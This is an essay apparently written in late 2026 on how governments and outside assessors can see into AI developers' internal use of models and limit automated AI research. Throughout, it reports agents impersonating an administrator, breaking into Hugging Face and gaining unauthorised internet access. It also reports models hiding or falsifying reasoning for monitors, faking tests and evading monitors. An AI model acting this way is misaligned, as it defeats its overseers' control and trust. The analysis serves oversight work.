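These facts are most useful in combination. An agent that sometimes breaks rules is far more dangerous if it can switch off its own monitor than if it can only edit a test file. Of these facts, incidents are the ones companies have most reason to delay disclosing. *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026) describes how OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board to work on tasks together. Some imitated an administrator's username by swapping one letter for a nearly identical Cyrillic one. OpenAI disclosed this in September 2026 but had apparently known about it for months.

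### What the laws require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers AI developers' internal use of their models. It applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, and places the most requirements on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model evades their oversight. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they propose, they must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. California exempts these summaries from its public records law.

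Other parts of SB 53 are weaker on internal systems. Stix and colleagues reviewed more than twenty passed or proposed American and European legal texts and found that "deploy" could usually mean more than public release. SB 53, passed five months later, excludes internal use by defining "deploy" as making a model available to a third party. Developers must publish a transparency report when they deploy a new model, so they don't have to publish one for a model they only use internally.

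Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But a loss of control counts as one only if it causes death or injury. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody. As the law is worded, OpenAI would therefore have had to report it only if the agents had also deceived the company to get past its controls, in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

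The company decides how strong its framework is. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), who assessed twelve such frameworks against 65 criteria, note that new laws increasingly build these documents into reporting requirements. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, complained in October that Anthropic had written a separate, weaker "frontier compliance framework" with no binding provisions on internal deployment. Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Amodei defended it as necessary for flexibility. If Calvin read it correctly, Anthropic could change much of its internal practice without breaking this framework. Even if it did break the framework, the maximum fine for each violation is $1 million, which is trivial for a company of that size.

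New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it copies most of California's duties, including those on internal use. It requires developers to report an incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers.

The European Union's AI Act is less clear. Its duties for general-purpose models begin when a developer places a model on the European market, and it excludes research, testing and development before that point. One of its recitals (explanatory passages that guide interpretation) exempts a company's own model when it is used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product. Under the recital's next sentence, the duties for models posing "systemic risk", the most capable class, should always apply. The sentence after that excludes models used only for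 research and prototyping before release. An internal model that automates AI research could fall under either of these last two sentences.

The EU's code of practice, a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the Act, fills part of the gap. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a report on each model with systemic risk when they put it on the market. The report describes how the company itself uses the model, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. The Office would learn a good deal about automated research from this, though usually only after the model is on sale. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code, while Meta refused. Since August 2026 the European Commission has also been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover.

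### How much an outside assessor can see

METR's work is the best test so far of what outsiders can learn about an AI developer with its consent. METR (2025) reviewed an Anthropic report on sabotage by AI and received the unredacted text, along with an internal critique by Anthropic staff. Much of METR's later work was timed to model releases and relied on less detailed information. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had ten business days of access to the model, scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and one interview. Anthropic could edit the summary before publication.

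METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was a larger experiment. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. They also supplied non-public information about how they used and monitored AI and how fast they were progressing. The report concluded that the companies' AI agents could plausibly have started small operations without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made those operations very hard to stop.

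This kind of access reveals things that no release document would. One METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving AI, and disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) adds that the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes, as they can read a model's written reasoning. METR now thinks that regularly assessing a whole company is much more promising than assessing one model at its release.

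The four companies had no right to approve the final report, which was an improvement on earlier arrangements. But each could have withdrawn without the public knowing at any point before it approved the use of its information. Each could also redact its non-public information, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to the conclusions. METR admits that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor central, and that it tried not to invite comparisons between companies, because its work depends on good relations with them. Readers therefore learned about the companies as a group, but not which had the weakest monitoring. The report also came out two months after the period it covers.

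Evaluators that refuse payment, as METR does, avoid one source of pressure, but they still need a developer's permission to test a model that exists only on its servers. The list in METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* includes three assessments from 2025 done without any company's involvement, all of which concern DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese models that anyone can download.

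In October, Anthropic widened the access it gives independent evaluators. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would have access similar to employees'. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six people received company equipment, desks and use of internal tools, and that Anthropic kept the right to require some redactions.

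Anthropic had the right to redact METR's November assessment of its research speed, and it used that right heavily. According to Mowshowitz, METR saw figures on pretraining, reinforcement learning and computing power, scores for internal models, forecasts for a future model, and the company's own analyses of how much AI speeds up its work. The redactions included the analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR could state its main conclusions freely, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. A regulator who wants to see the rest can use that table to decide what to ask for.

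### The dispute over Anthropic's threshold

A developer's own risk report is the quickest way to publish a lot of detail, but the company decides what goes into it. Anthropic's August 2026 report ran to 186 pages and covered February to July. In it, the company admitted that it had taken eleven months to notice a gap in a filter against chemical and biological misuse, according to a blog commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). But Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objects that the company left cyberattacks out of its core threats. The company had also replaced simple statements of its risk thresholds with more detailed ones.

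Outside review has already exposed weak reasoning in these reports. METR wrote of the February edition that if it had relied only on the evidence Anthropic presented, it would probably have rejected the conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

The August dispute was about whether Anthropic had already reached a threshold in its safety policy. Brinsa reports that METR suggested "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two", because the private estimate of the speed-up was so close to two. METR said only that it was plausible that the July models had crossed the early-warning threshold. After reading the November assessment, Cotra judged that Anthropic had crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

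Five days after METR published, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its stock market listing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. METR's and Anthropic's numbers were never far apart. But almost four months passed between the July models and METR's review, which is a long delay if research is moving at twice its old speed. Whether a company has reached a threshold that requires it to act should not depend on its own choice between "roughly two" and "less than two".

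### Auditors, whistleblowers and subpoenas

Auditors could make outside checks routine. Companies that signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026 pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported in early December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors will start work before they have a common standard.

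Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague for auditors to confirm or refute, and that there is no settled method for measuring the risk. Cotra wants outsiders to investigate and publish their evidence first, so that standards can be developed from it. Meanwhile, audits are still worthwhile for simpler facts that auditors can already check, such as whether a company's list of internal models is complete or whether its agents had the permissions it reported.

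Employees know about problems long before auditors do. SB 53 protects staff who report a serious danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people within the company, and it requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel. However, the law covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees can rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report a breach of law but gives less help to those who report a danger that breaks no law.

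Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years on pretraining research at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in a public post in September 2026. The post reached 159 million views, according to *The AI safety vibe shift* (Newton, 2026). SB 53's special protection would probably not have covered a pretraining researcher, and the law does not protect social media posts. Public warnings can change public opinion without giving regulators anything to inspect, because departing staff cannot lawfully take the documents with them.

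Mowshowitz backs the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full METR assessment and whatever else the company knows. A company generally cannot refuse a congressional subpoena by claiming trade secrecy, though a committee may agree to keep the material confidential. This makes a subpoena the strongest tool for obtaining redacted evidence, but it is poorly suited to routine monitoring because it needs political support and a committee that knows what to ask for.

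| Channel | Who sees what | How soon | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company risk reports | The public sees what the company selects | Every few months | Anything the company considers too sensitive |
| Outside assessors | A few specialists see internal models and data; the public sees their findings | Weeks or months after the fact | Whatever the agreement lets the company redact |
| Reports to government | Officials see summaries and certain incidents | Days for incidents, about three months for internal use | The data behind a summary, and incidents outside the legal definition |
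| Auditors under the accord | Each auditor sees what its contract covers | From 2027 in practice | Depends on the contract |
| Whistleblowers | Officials or the public hear what one employee knows | At any time, unpredictably | Most documents, and the work of other teams |
| Subpoenas | A committee sees the documents it asks for | Often months | Whatever the committee does not know to request |

A government that could add only one of these should probably choose regular reports on internal systems, backed by a right to send in specialists. With reports alone, officials would depend on the company's summary, and if specialists needed an invitation, the company could withdraw it.

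### What disclosure costs

Anthropic says it cannot publish everything because malicious actors could use some of the information, and because details of its computing power and training are commercially sensitive. It said it made the November redactions to avoid accelerating other developers. That reason is strongest on the research-led view, where inside knowledge is also most urgent. If automated research is starting to speed up further research, a detailed account of how one company achieved this would help its rivals follow and leave everyone less time to respond. On the deployment-led view, a leak would mainly cost the company money.

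This reason also serves Anthropic's commercial interest, and the public can't check whether it justifies each redaction, though a government official with security clearance could. Under SB 53, a developer that redacts its published documents must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and must keep the unredacted version for five years. Extending that rule to outside assessments would be a small burden on companies.

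Every assessor who holds secrets is another target for thieves. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to its account for public models in March. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they got no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near-misses and spent more on security. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they discuss it by codename. A government office that received the same secrets from every developer would be an even more attractive target and would need stronger protection.

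Secrecy also harms safety. Cotra points out that social and legal barriers make it hard for developers to share details with competitors privately, so they learn mostly from what the others publish. If a company redacts how its monitors work, its rivals cannot copy the good ones. Outside scientists also need the evidence to tell a tough evaluator from a friendly one. Cotra accepts that complete openness is impossible. METR's own investigation of the Hugging Face incident included an appendix on its methods but left out its prompts and code.

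Disclosing training methods, or how a developer divides computing power between experiments, could help a rival move faster. Incident counts, lists of permissions and an overall figure for the pace of research would help a rival much less, and they cover most of what an outsider needs to know. A developer could publish those and give the rest to assessors and cleared officials. Exact details of how to fool a monitor should also go only to them, at least until the developer has fixed the weakness.

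### The debate over keeping models internal

In November 2026, Mills reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe the companies' strongest models can be released safely. The report drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. They described models that are difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and that sometimes hide their reasoning or write a false version of it for the monitors. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

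An intermediate idea is to keep future frontier models inside the companies. The public would still benefit through products and work in science and mathematics, but nobody outside the companies would use the models directly. This would prevent criminals from misusing them and give researchers time to work on safety before millions of people depend on a system. It would protect much less against a model that its own developer cannot control, since the Hugging Face break-in began in an internal test. It would also leave the developer free to use the model to build the next one.

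An Anthropic spokesperson made a similar point to Mills: "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The company said its responsibility begins in training and covers its own use of models, and that it may slow down or hold back even if doing so hurts the company. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could delay releases. Some employees doubt that executives will put safety before profit, and outsiders cannot yet judge who is right.

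Most disclosure is required only when a developer releases a model, so a developer that kept its models internal would also avoid most disclosure. It would not have to produce a transparency report in California and might not have to produce one for the EU's AI Office. In the United States, the only regular report still legally required on the model itself would be a summary of internal risks, which the developer would send every few months to officials in California and, from January, New York.

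## Setting limits on automated AI research

A regulator who learned that AI does most of a developer's research would still need a rule for when to slow or stop that research. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to help build the tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, responded that "pacing" is vague and could cover many different policies.

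Turning a request for limits on automated AI research into a rule requires deciding how to define the activity, what threshold to set, who judges whether a developer has reached it, what happens then, and how to check that the developer complies. The order matters because nobody can apply a threshold without knowing what it measures, and even a precise threshold achieves little if no response follows. People who hold the research-led view want these decisions made now because automated research might later move too fast for legislators. People who hold the deployment-led view think most of the limits would do little good, though some would also impose little burden.

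### What counts as self-improvement

Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, asks whether a coding agent that improves a training pipeline counts as recursive self-improvement, and whether one that runs experiments and selects the best results does. Lorica doubts that anyone could say what a ban would prohibit without answering both questions.

Suppose an engineer asks a coding assistant to make a training program run faster, then reads the change and accepts it. The assistant has helped to improve its successor, so a literal ban on AI that improves AI would cover this work, along with most of the programming at every AI company. There is little reason to forbid it, because the engineer chose the goal and checked the result. A regulator would need little more than a record of who approved the change.

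Suppose a researcher gives an agent a supply of chips and asks it to cut the cost of training a model by a tenth. Overnight the agent designs and runs two hundred variations, discards most of them and recommends one, which the researcher approves in the morning. The researcher is formally in charge, but the agent decided which results the researcher would see. The risk depends on how much compute the agent can use before anyone checks its work, and on whether it can alter the test used to judge its results.

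By August 2026, Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's research work, according to company figures cited in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026). Leading a task corresponds to a 4 on Epoch AI's scale, which means a person still approves the result.

In a closed loop, the AI system chooses and runs the research, trains and tests a successor, and hands it the next round of work without needing anyone's approval. Any sensible definition covers this, but a company could escape a badly drafted one by having an employee click "approve" once a round. The definition should therefore depend on whether that employee understood the work well enough to refuse.

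Anthropic told investors on 2 November that it had no plan to let Claude design and build its successors without meaningful human oversight and understanding, even if that became technically feasible. The company was also considering changing its safety policy to preserve human control, according to a Chinese news report, 杨's *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛* (2026).

Narayanan regards closed-loop self-improvement as a better target for regulation than compute thresholds, such as California's 10^26 operations. Training compute is easy to measure but a poor guide to what the finished system does. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) warned that compute-based rules may quickly go out of date, partly because a system's abilities increasingly come from the software around the model and the computing power used to run it. Both views can also accept a rule against closed-loop self-improvement, because those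 who think it unlikely or harmless lose little from the rule.

A rule that applied only to closed loops would not cover agents that run and select experiments, which can speed up developers' work a great deal. It makes more sense to require records for coding assistants, limits on compute and permissions for agents that run experiments, and prior approval for closed loops.

### The companies' own thresholds

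Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026 version) gives two ways to reach its threshold for automated research. The first is a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times their cost. The second is "dramatic acceleration", meaning Anthropic observes or expects AI progress to be twice as fast as it would be without significant help from AI.

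Doubling the rate of progress here means making two normal years' gains in one. If compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold gain overall, then progress at double the rate brings an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in one year. The new pace must also be double the fastest that Anthropic has sustained without much AI help over at least three generations of models. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the change, and the trend must seem likely to lead to still greater acceleration.

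Anthropic narrowed this definition in July. The company does not count the threshold as met if AI greatly speeds up research but other factors keep the overall pace level. That fits its aim of detecting the start of an intelligence explosion. But under this definition, AI could take over most of the research, and staff could lose track of it, without reaching the threshold, as long as progress stayed steady and the models could not quite replace everyone.

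OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 set two levels for automated AI research. A model reached "High" if it helped every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would have in 2024. It reached "Critical" if it could fully automate AI research, or if a generation's worth of progress took a fifth as long as in 2024 for several months. At that point OpenAI would halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 set one level for AI that had substantially accelerated progress beyond historical rates, and another for AI that could do all the work of any Google team trying to improve AI, at similar cost.

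Progress at twice the old pace can be enough to meet Anthropic's threshold, but it falls far short of the fivefold speed in OpenAI's Critical level. Two companies could therefore have identical research programmes, and only one would have to act.

The online essay *AI breakout time* proposes a threshold based on how long a skilled and well-funded team would need to get from the permitted systems to gravely dangerous ones. A regulator would estimate that time and tighten the limits whenever it fell too low. This threshold does not depend on any company's past pace and is closer to what people fear, but it requires a forecast that experts would dispute.

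### Anthropic's November statement

Anthropic said in its amended prospectus of 2 November that it "may imminently meet" its threshold, and in the next amendment, on 10 November, that it had done so. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that on 9 November the company published a system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 in which it judged that this model had not met the threshold, though it called that judgement uncertain. The card is compatible with the 10 November filing because it concerned one model, while the filing concerned where the company's research was heading.

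It is sensible to let expectations count, because by the time benchmarks show that progress has accelerated, the research behind the new models is already finished. Anthropic admitted in the filing that it had noticed a past acceleration only afterwards. But outsiders cannot check a forecast they have not seen. Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them or when, and it had redacted its forecasts from METR's assessment.

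Reaching the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to slow down. The company plans to log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff and AI systems. It also plans ambitious security research and systematic tests of Claude's tendencies. It will report on all this and have at least one outside expert review the reports. Anthropic recommends a much stricter standard for the industry as a whole, under which developers would make a strong case that no malicious insider, including the chief executive, could use their systems to help cause a catastrophe. The company says it cannot commit to meeting that standard unilaterally.

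Under a stricter version of the policy, in force until February 2026, Anthropic pledged to stop training if its models reached a certain threshold and it could not be sure they would be safe. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, one executive said that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call the rewrite the policy's most significant update so far.

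Two commitments to delay remain for models past the threshold. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can show that it has contained the risk of catastrophe or no longer has a significant lead. It will also delay if every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures and Anthropic's are weaker. Neither commitment covers a close race in which some developers are careless, which is the most likely situation and the one where a delay might matter most. In such a race, Anthropic promises only to "strongly consider" pausing.

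Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the risk assessment is good enough and whether development goes ahead. They need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps to oversee the company, only if the decision relies heavily on the argument that rivals create much of the risk anyway. So the company sets the threshold, judges whether it has reached it and chooses the response, though it thinks third parties should eventually decide whether each developer's case for safety is adequate.

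### Limits on the models that do the research

The simplest proposal is for developers to evaluate an internal model before they use it to build the next one. The evaluation would test whether the model sabotages experiments, hides its mistakes or gets past its monitors. Lorica considers this practical in principle but doubts that a company's own assessment would be enough. Developers can pause training briefly when they have to. In September, OpenAI paused some training while it strengthened its defences, after an internal model exploited a badly configured network to gain limited internet access.

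*How to pace the US frontier*, by AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, suggests that companies should use a model for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. This mandatory delay would apply regardless of test results. It would slow the loop, because each new system would have to wait before it could help build another. It would also postpone the point at which a company's research depends on a system capable of sabotaging it. The public would probably get new models before the companies' own researchers, who now get them first.

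The delay has the most effect when progress is fastest. If AI's research ability doubled every year, to take an invented figure, a nine-month-old model would be about 60% as capable as the newest one, and researchers would lose little by using it. If it doubled every three months, the older model would be only an eighth as capable. People who doubt that an intelligence explosion is coming should therefore expect the rule to slow research only a little.

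Lorica is less convinced by versions that require three to nine months of public use first, because the public may not discover what a model would do with access to a company's research tools and training systems. That is a good objection to treating public use as a safety test, but it does not affect the argument about speed. Enforcement is a bigger problem. Auditors would have to decide whether what a model was doing counted as AI research, which again is hard to define. AI Futures Project thinks auditors could learn to do this with some trial and error.

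Another proposal, from AI Futures Project, is to limit how companies use their compute. It suggests that they might have to use at least 70% to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. Since regulators would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, companies would have to publish the code and results from the safety share, with limited exceptions. A company that used that share to improve its models would then be funding research that helped its competitors. The group would start the safety share at about 5%, so that companies could do little harm even by misusing all of it, and raise it once the arrangement worked.

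Fixed shares slow progress most while models are still fairly weak, when extra time is least valuable. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, felipecalerof prefers adjustable limits, such as a cap that rises at a rate regulators control, because an early pause uses up time before anyone knows when the dangerous period will come.

AI Futures Project prefers a ceiling on risk, enforced by outside assessors. In its example, each company could create up to about a 1% risk of existential catastrophe a month. Such a rule would reward a company for choosing safer designs, not only for moving slowly. But nobody can yet measure this risk to within a factor of ten. The group also admits that a biased or incompetent government could misuse a rule that depends so much on judgement. Limits based on compute shares or model ages are cruder, but an auditor can check them.

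### Testing whether staff still understand the work

In October 2026 Bodkin and colleagues proposed a "comprehension audit", which would let a developer continue a piece of research only if the staff responsible for it could show that they understood it.

Independent auditors working inside the company would choose a contribution, such as a new training recipe or a completed experiment. After studying it, they would call the staff responsible, at short notice, to a meeting of perhaps ninety minutes. The staff could use AI to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or answer questions. Together, they would have to explain thoroughly how the contribution was designed, how the software behaves and why they made the main decisions. They would also need to understand the results well, but they would not have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since nobody in the field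 can fully do that.

The auditors would then give a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. After a failure, the company would have to pause any release that depended on the work, including internal use, until the staff could explain the work. If a unit failed repeatedly, the company would suspend that unit's right to release anything and withdraw the affected systems. Individuals would face no punishment, so they would have less reason to hide what they did not know.

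The company would not need to audit everything. If a share f of contributions would fail, and auditors pick n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one failure is

1 − (1 − f)^n

If a quarter of contributions would fail an audit, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only one contribution in twenty would fail, the chance falls to 58%, and reaching 99% takes 90 audits. Random audits are therefore good at detecting a general loss of understanding but poor at finding a single dangerous gap, so Bodkin and colleagues would also let auditors follow up on warning signs.

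Some evidence suggests that the problem is real. By June 2026, human reviewers in open-source AI projects from 224 organisations were leaving 36% as many comments per thousand lines of AI-assisted code as they had left on code in early 2024, and 46% as many on other code. Longer, simpler changes may partly explain the drop, and open projects may differ from those inside companies. But Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, has written, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

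No company has tried comprehension audits yet. They would require auditors as expert as the staff, and such people are scarce. Staff who understand a design well could also miss a flaw that a deceptive model had hidden in it, so the audits would have to supplement monitoring. But they address a weakness in nearly every other limit, because human approval offers little protection if the human does not know what the system has done.

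### Bills to ban self-improvement

Two members of Congress proposed bans in September. One of them, Ro Khanna, a Democratic representative from California, shared a summary of a planned Human Control Over AI Act. Stan (2026) reports in *'Civilizational extinction risk'* that the act would ban models that recursively improve themselves, or that change their own core objectives, containment or shutdown controls without human involvement. The ban would last until federal safeguards existed and a new agency approved the activity. The agency would also license the training of frontier models and receive reports from independent auditors inside every leading developer. Employees who disabled safeguards or kill switches could face criminal charges.

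Senator Bernie Sanders's bill, which is not law, would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Barrett's *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026).

Khanna would restrict recursive self-improvement, while Sanders would permanently ban superintelligence. Khanna's restriction could take effect before anything dangerous exists, and an agency could lift it if safety research succeeds. Sanders's ban would require someone to predict a system's capabilities before its training is finished, and developers can easily get such forecasts wrong. But the effect of Khanna's restriction depends on the definition of "recursively self-improve". If the term covers only a closed loop, developers could continue much as they do now, and if it covers every coding agent, they would have to stop most of their work.

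### Whether safety research can keep pace

Most of these limits are meant to give safety research more time, so their value depends on how quickly that research can advance. Chan, Padarath and colleagues warn that automation may speed up safety research less than capability research, because safety is harder to measure. A higher score on a coding test probably means that a model is better at coding, but a model that misbehaves less in a safety test may only have learned to hide its misbehavior.

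AI can already do some safety research well. In one Anthropic project, the company's models proposed and tested hypotheses on an open safety problem. The Institute for Progress reports that the models improved performance by 97% in five to seven days, while two human researchers improved it by 23% in about the same time. But Anthropic's models also significantly outperform people at speeding up AI training in a fixed time, so the safety result does not show that safety research is catching up. Chan, Padarath and colleagues found little data on whether AI helps safety teams as much as other teams, and they want companies to track the difference.

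The evidence is less clear on whether AI can judge which research is worth doing. The Institute for Progress sees signs of fast improvement, partly because Anthropic found over eight months that its models had rapidly become proficient at open-ended tasks from its technical staff. Chan, Padarath and colleagues describe an early experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, in some cases outperforming human experts. But many safety proposals have no benchmark score that would show which is better.

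Researchers must also be able to trust the AI that does the work. Bodkin and colleagues cite cases where AI systems left code incomplete or faked tests that were failing. A researcher who no longer reads the output closely is less likely to notice such problems.

The problem grows as AI takes over more of the safety work. Anthropic warns in its policy that, once a developer reaches the research threshold, AI systems might do much of the analysis behind the developer's risk assessments and might also be very good at deception. Anyone who relies on those assessments would have to consider whether the AI had manipulated the evidence.

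Careless or half-hearted work by AI would undermine a rule that reserves compute for safety. If, to use invented numbers, AI did all the safety work but completed only six of every ten tasks it could have, a 25% share of compute would achieve about as much as 15% used at full effort. A developer could look for such a gap by giving its models matched tasks, described once as safety research and once as capability research. A regulator that reserves compute for safety should require this test. For now, AI can speed up some safety research, but people should still choose the problems and check its work.

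### Enforcement, lost benefits and rivals

Companies could try to evade any of these rules, for example by generating training data before a pause begins, or by training a model to hide its research ability from evaluators so that regulators do not tighten the limits. AI Futures Project thinks auditors could expose a hidden ability by giving the model extra training on research tasks and watching for an unexpected jump in its performance. A secret project at the frontier would also need a lot of compute, which companies already track closely. Enforcement is therefore most plausible for the few developers with the largest data centres, and it would not stop people from running small research loops on models that anyone can download.

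Slower progress would also harm people by making them wait longer for new medicines and other benefits. The Institute for Progress takes this seriously and proposes limits that would apply only if automated research passed a threshold for severe risk. Companies would then move chips and staff from the riskiest research to safety work, or to serving customers and building applications. People who expect change to come from wide deployment would see little loss in this, because they think the benefits come from using AI. A conditional rule is also easier to agree on, because people who think automated research will never become dangerous expect the limits never to apply. Without such a rule, a frightened public might demand something cruder, such as the recently proposed ban on AI data centres.

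The hardest objection to answer is that rivals would gain. If one company slows down alone, its competitors catch up, and the least careful of them may determine how fast the field moves. A national rule solves this within one country by binding every developer there, but it doesn't bind developers abroad. AI Futures Project replies that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have weaker models to imitate and fewer advances to steal. That is plausible up to a point, but Chinese developers also do their own research, so a long American slowdown would eventually use up the American lead. After that, slowing down safely would require an agreement with China that each side could verify.

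The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have both said they would support managing the pace of AI development. In June, Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* that Anthropic wanted all developers, itself included, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow its model improvements. Chan and Huamani (2026) note in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR was working inside Anthropic at the time on the assessment that found the company's own progress had doubled in speed.

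## Preparing institutions for AI in wide use

A slowdown at the leading developers would change little about the AI that hospitals, banks and benefit offices already use. On the deployment-led view, most of the work is in institutions like these, and much of it falls to people who have never trained a model, such as medical regulators and the staff who maintain a bank's software. Narayanan and Kapoor set out a programme for them in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute.

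### Why most risk would lie in deployment

Their main example is phishing, in which attackers use fake messages to steal passwords. An attacker might search social media for a company's employees, pick out those who share personal details and send each one a tailored email. A model asked to write one of these emails cannot distinguish fraud from a marketing campaign, because only the attacker's own software contains the whole plan. Training the model to refuse such requests would turn away honest users, and attackers could still disguise their requests. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training work better, and companies have spent decades improving them against human attackers. The equivalent defences against biological weapons are controls on dangerous materials and the screening of orders.

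Narayanan and Kapoor extend the argument to misalignment, in which an AI system acts against the intentions of its developer or user. Organisations give a system important work only after it has done well at less important work. If a robot stole paperclips because someone had told it to fetch them quickly, its owner would shut it down and redesign it long before putting it in charge of anything important. A deceptive system might behave well until it had power, but Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem that developers can work on before and after release.

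The argument is stronger for misuse than for misalignment. An email filter can stop a fake message regardless of who wrote it. Extending trust gradually works only if a system's early failures are harmless and seen by someone who can withdraw that trust. The OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during internal tests, before any customer could lose trust in them.

If AI is a normal technology, many of its most important harms, including inequality, surveillance, job losses and a weaker press, come from people and organisations using AI for their own ends, without any malfunction or attack. Such harms can be hard to trace. After a car crash, investigators can often tell whether a part failed, and the manufacturer's reputation suffers immediately. But researchers still disagree about how social media feeds have affected society, which is one reason regulators have been slow to act. When an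 AI product's harms are similarly hard to trace, regulators have to start gathering evidence before the harm is obvious.

### What resilience means

Narayanan and Kapoor take their idea of resilience from Marchant and Stevens, who compared four approaches to governing new technology. Risk analysis and precaution come before release, and both require someone to foresee the harm. Liability makes the responsible party pay after harm occurs, but causes can be hard to prove and fear of lawsuits can discourage useful products. Resilience means preparing to limit the damage from harms nobody predicted.

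The theft of a powerful AI model, or a sudden improvement in hackers' abilities, is a shock. It leads to harm if, for example, someone uses the model to shut down a hospital with outdated software. A resilient society makes such harm less likely and recovers faster if it happens. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) points to a tension between preserving a system and changing it. A hospital that can work from paper records during an attack preserves its service, but it remains vulnerable until it replaces the software.

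*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given AI capability at a given level of diffusion, that is, without changing what AI can do or who has it. The paper recommends avoiding harmful uses, defending against those that still happen and remedying the damage. For example, if criminals clone customers' voices to authorise bank transfers, police can make the crime riskier to attempt, banks can hold unusual transfers until the customer confirms them another way, and a compensation scheme can refund victims. A regulator can use the three steps as a checklist to find gaps, such as a bank that has excellent fraud detection but no plan for the customers it fails to protect.

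The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes current resilience efforts as "uneven and largely untested", and notes that some tools, such as software that detects AI-generated content, are at an early stage.

### The four groups of measures

| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| General societal resilience | Protecting democracy, a free press and fair labour markets |
| Technical and institutional capacity | Research on AI risks, AI experts in government, transparency from developers, public understanding of AI, international cooperation |
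| Measures useful on any future | Early warning systems, reports of harmful events, legal protection for researchers and whistleblowers, help for defenders who adopt AI |
| Measures that suit a normal technology but could make a superintelligence harder to control | Open models, more competition, wide access to AI for defence, several regulators instead of one |

Narayanan and Kapoor call the first three groups "no regret" policies and hope people on both sides will support them. They would pursue the last group cautiously and be ready to change course.

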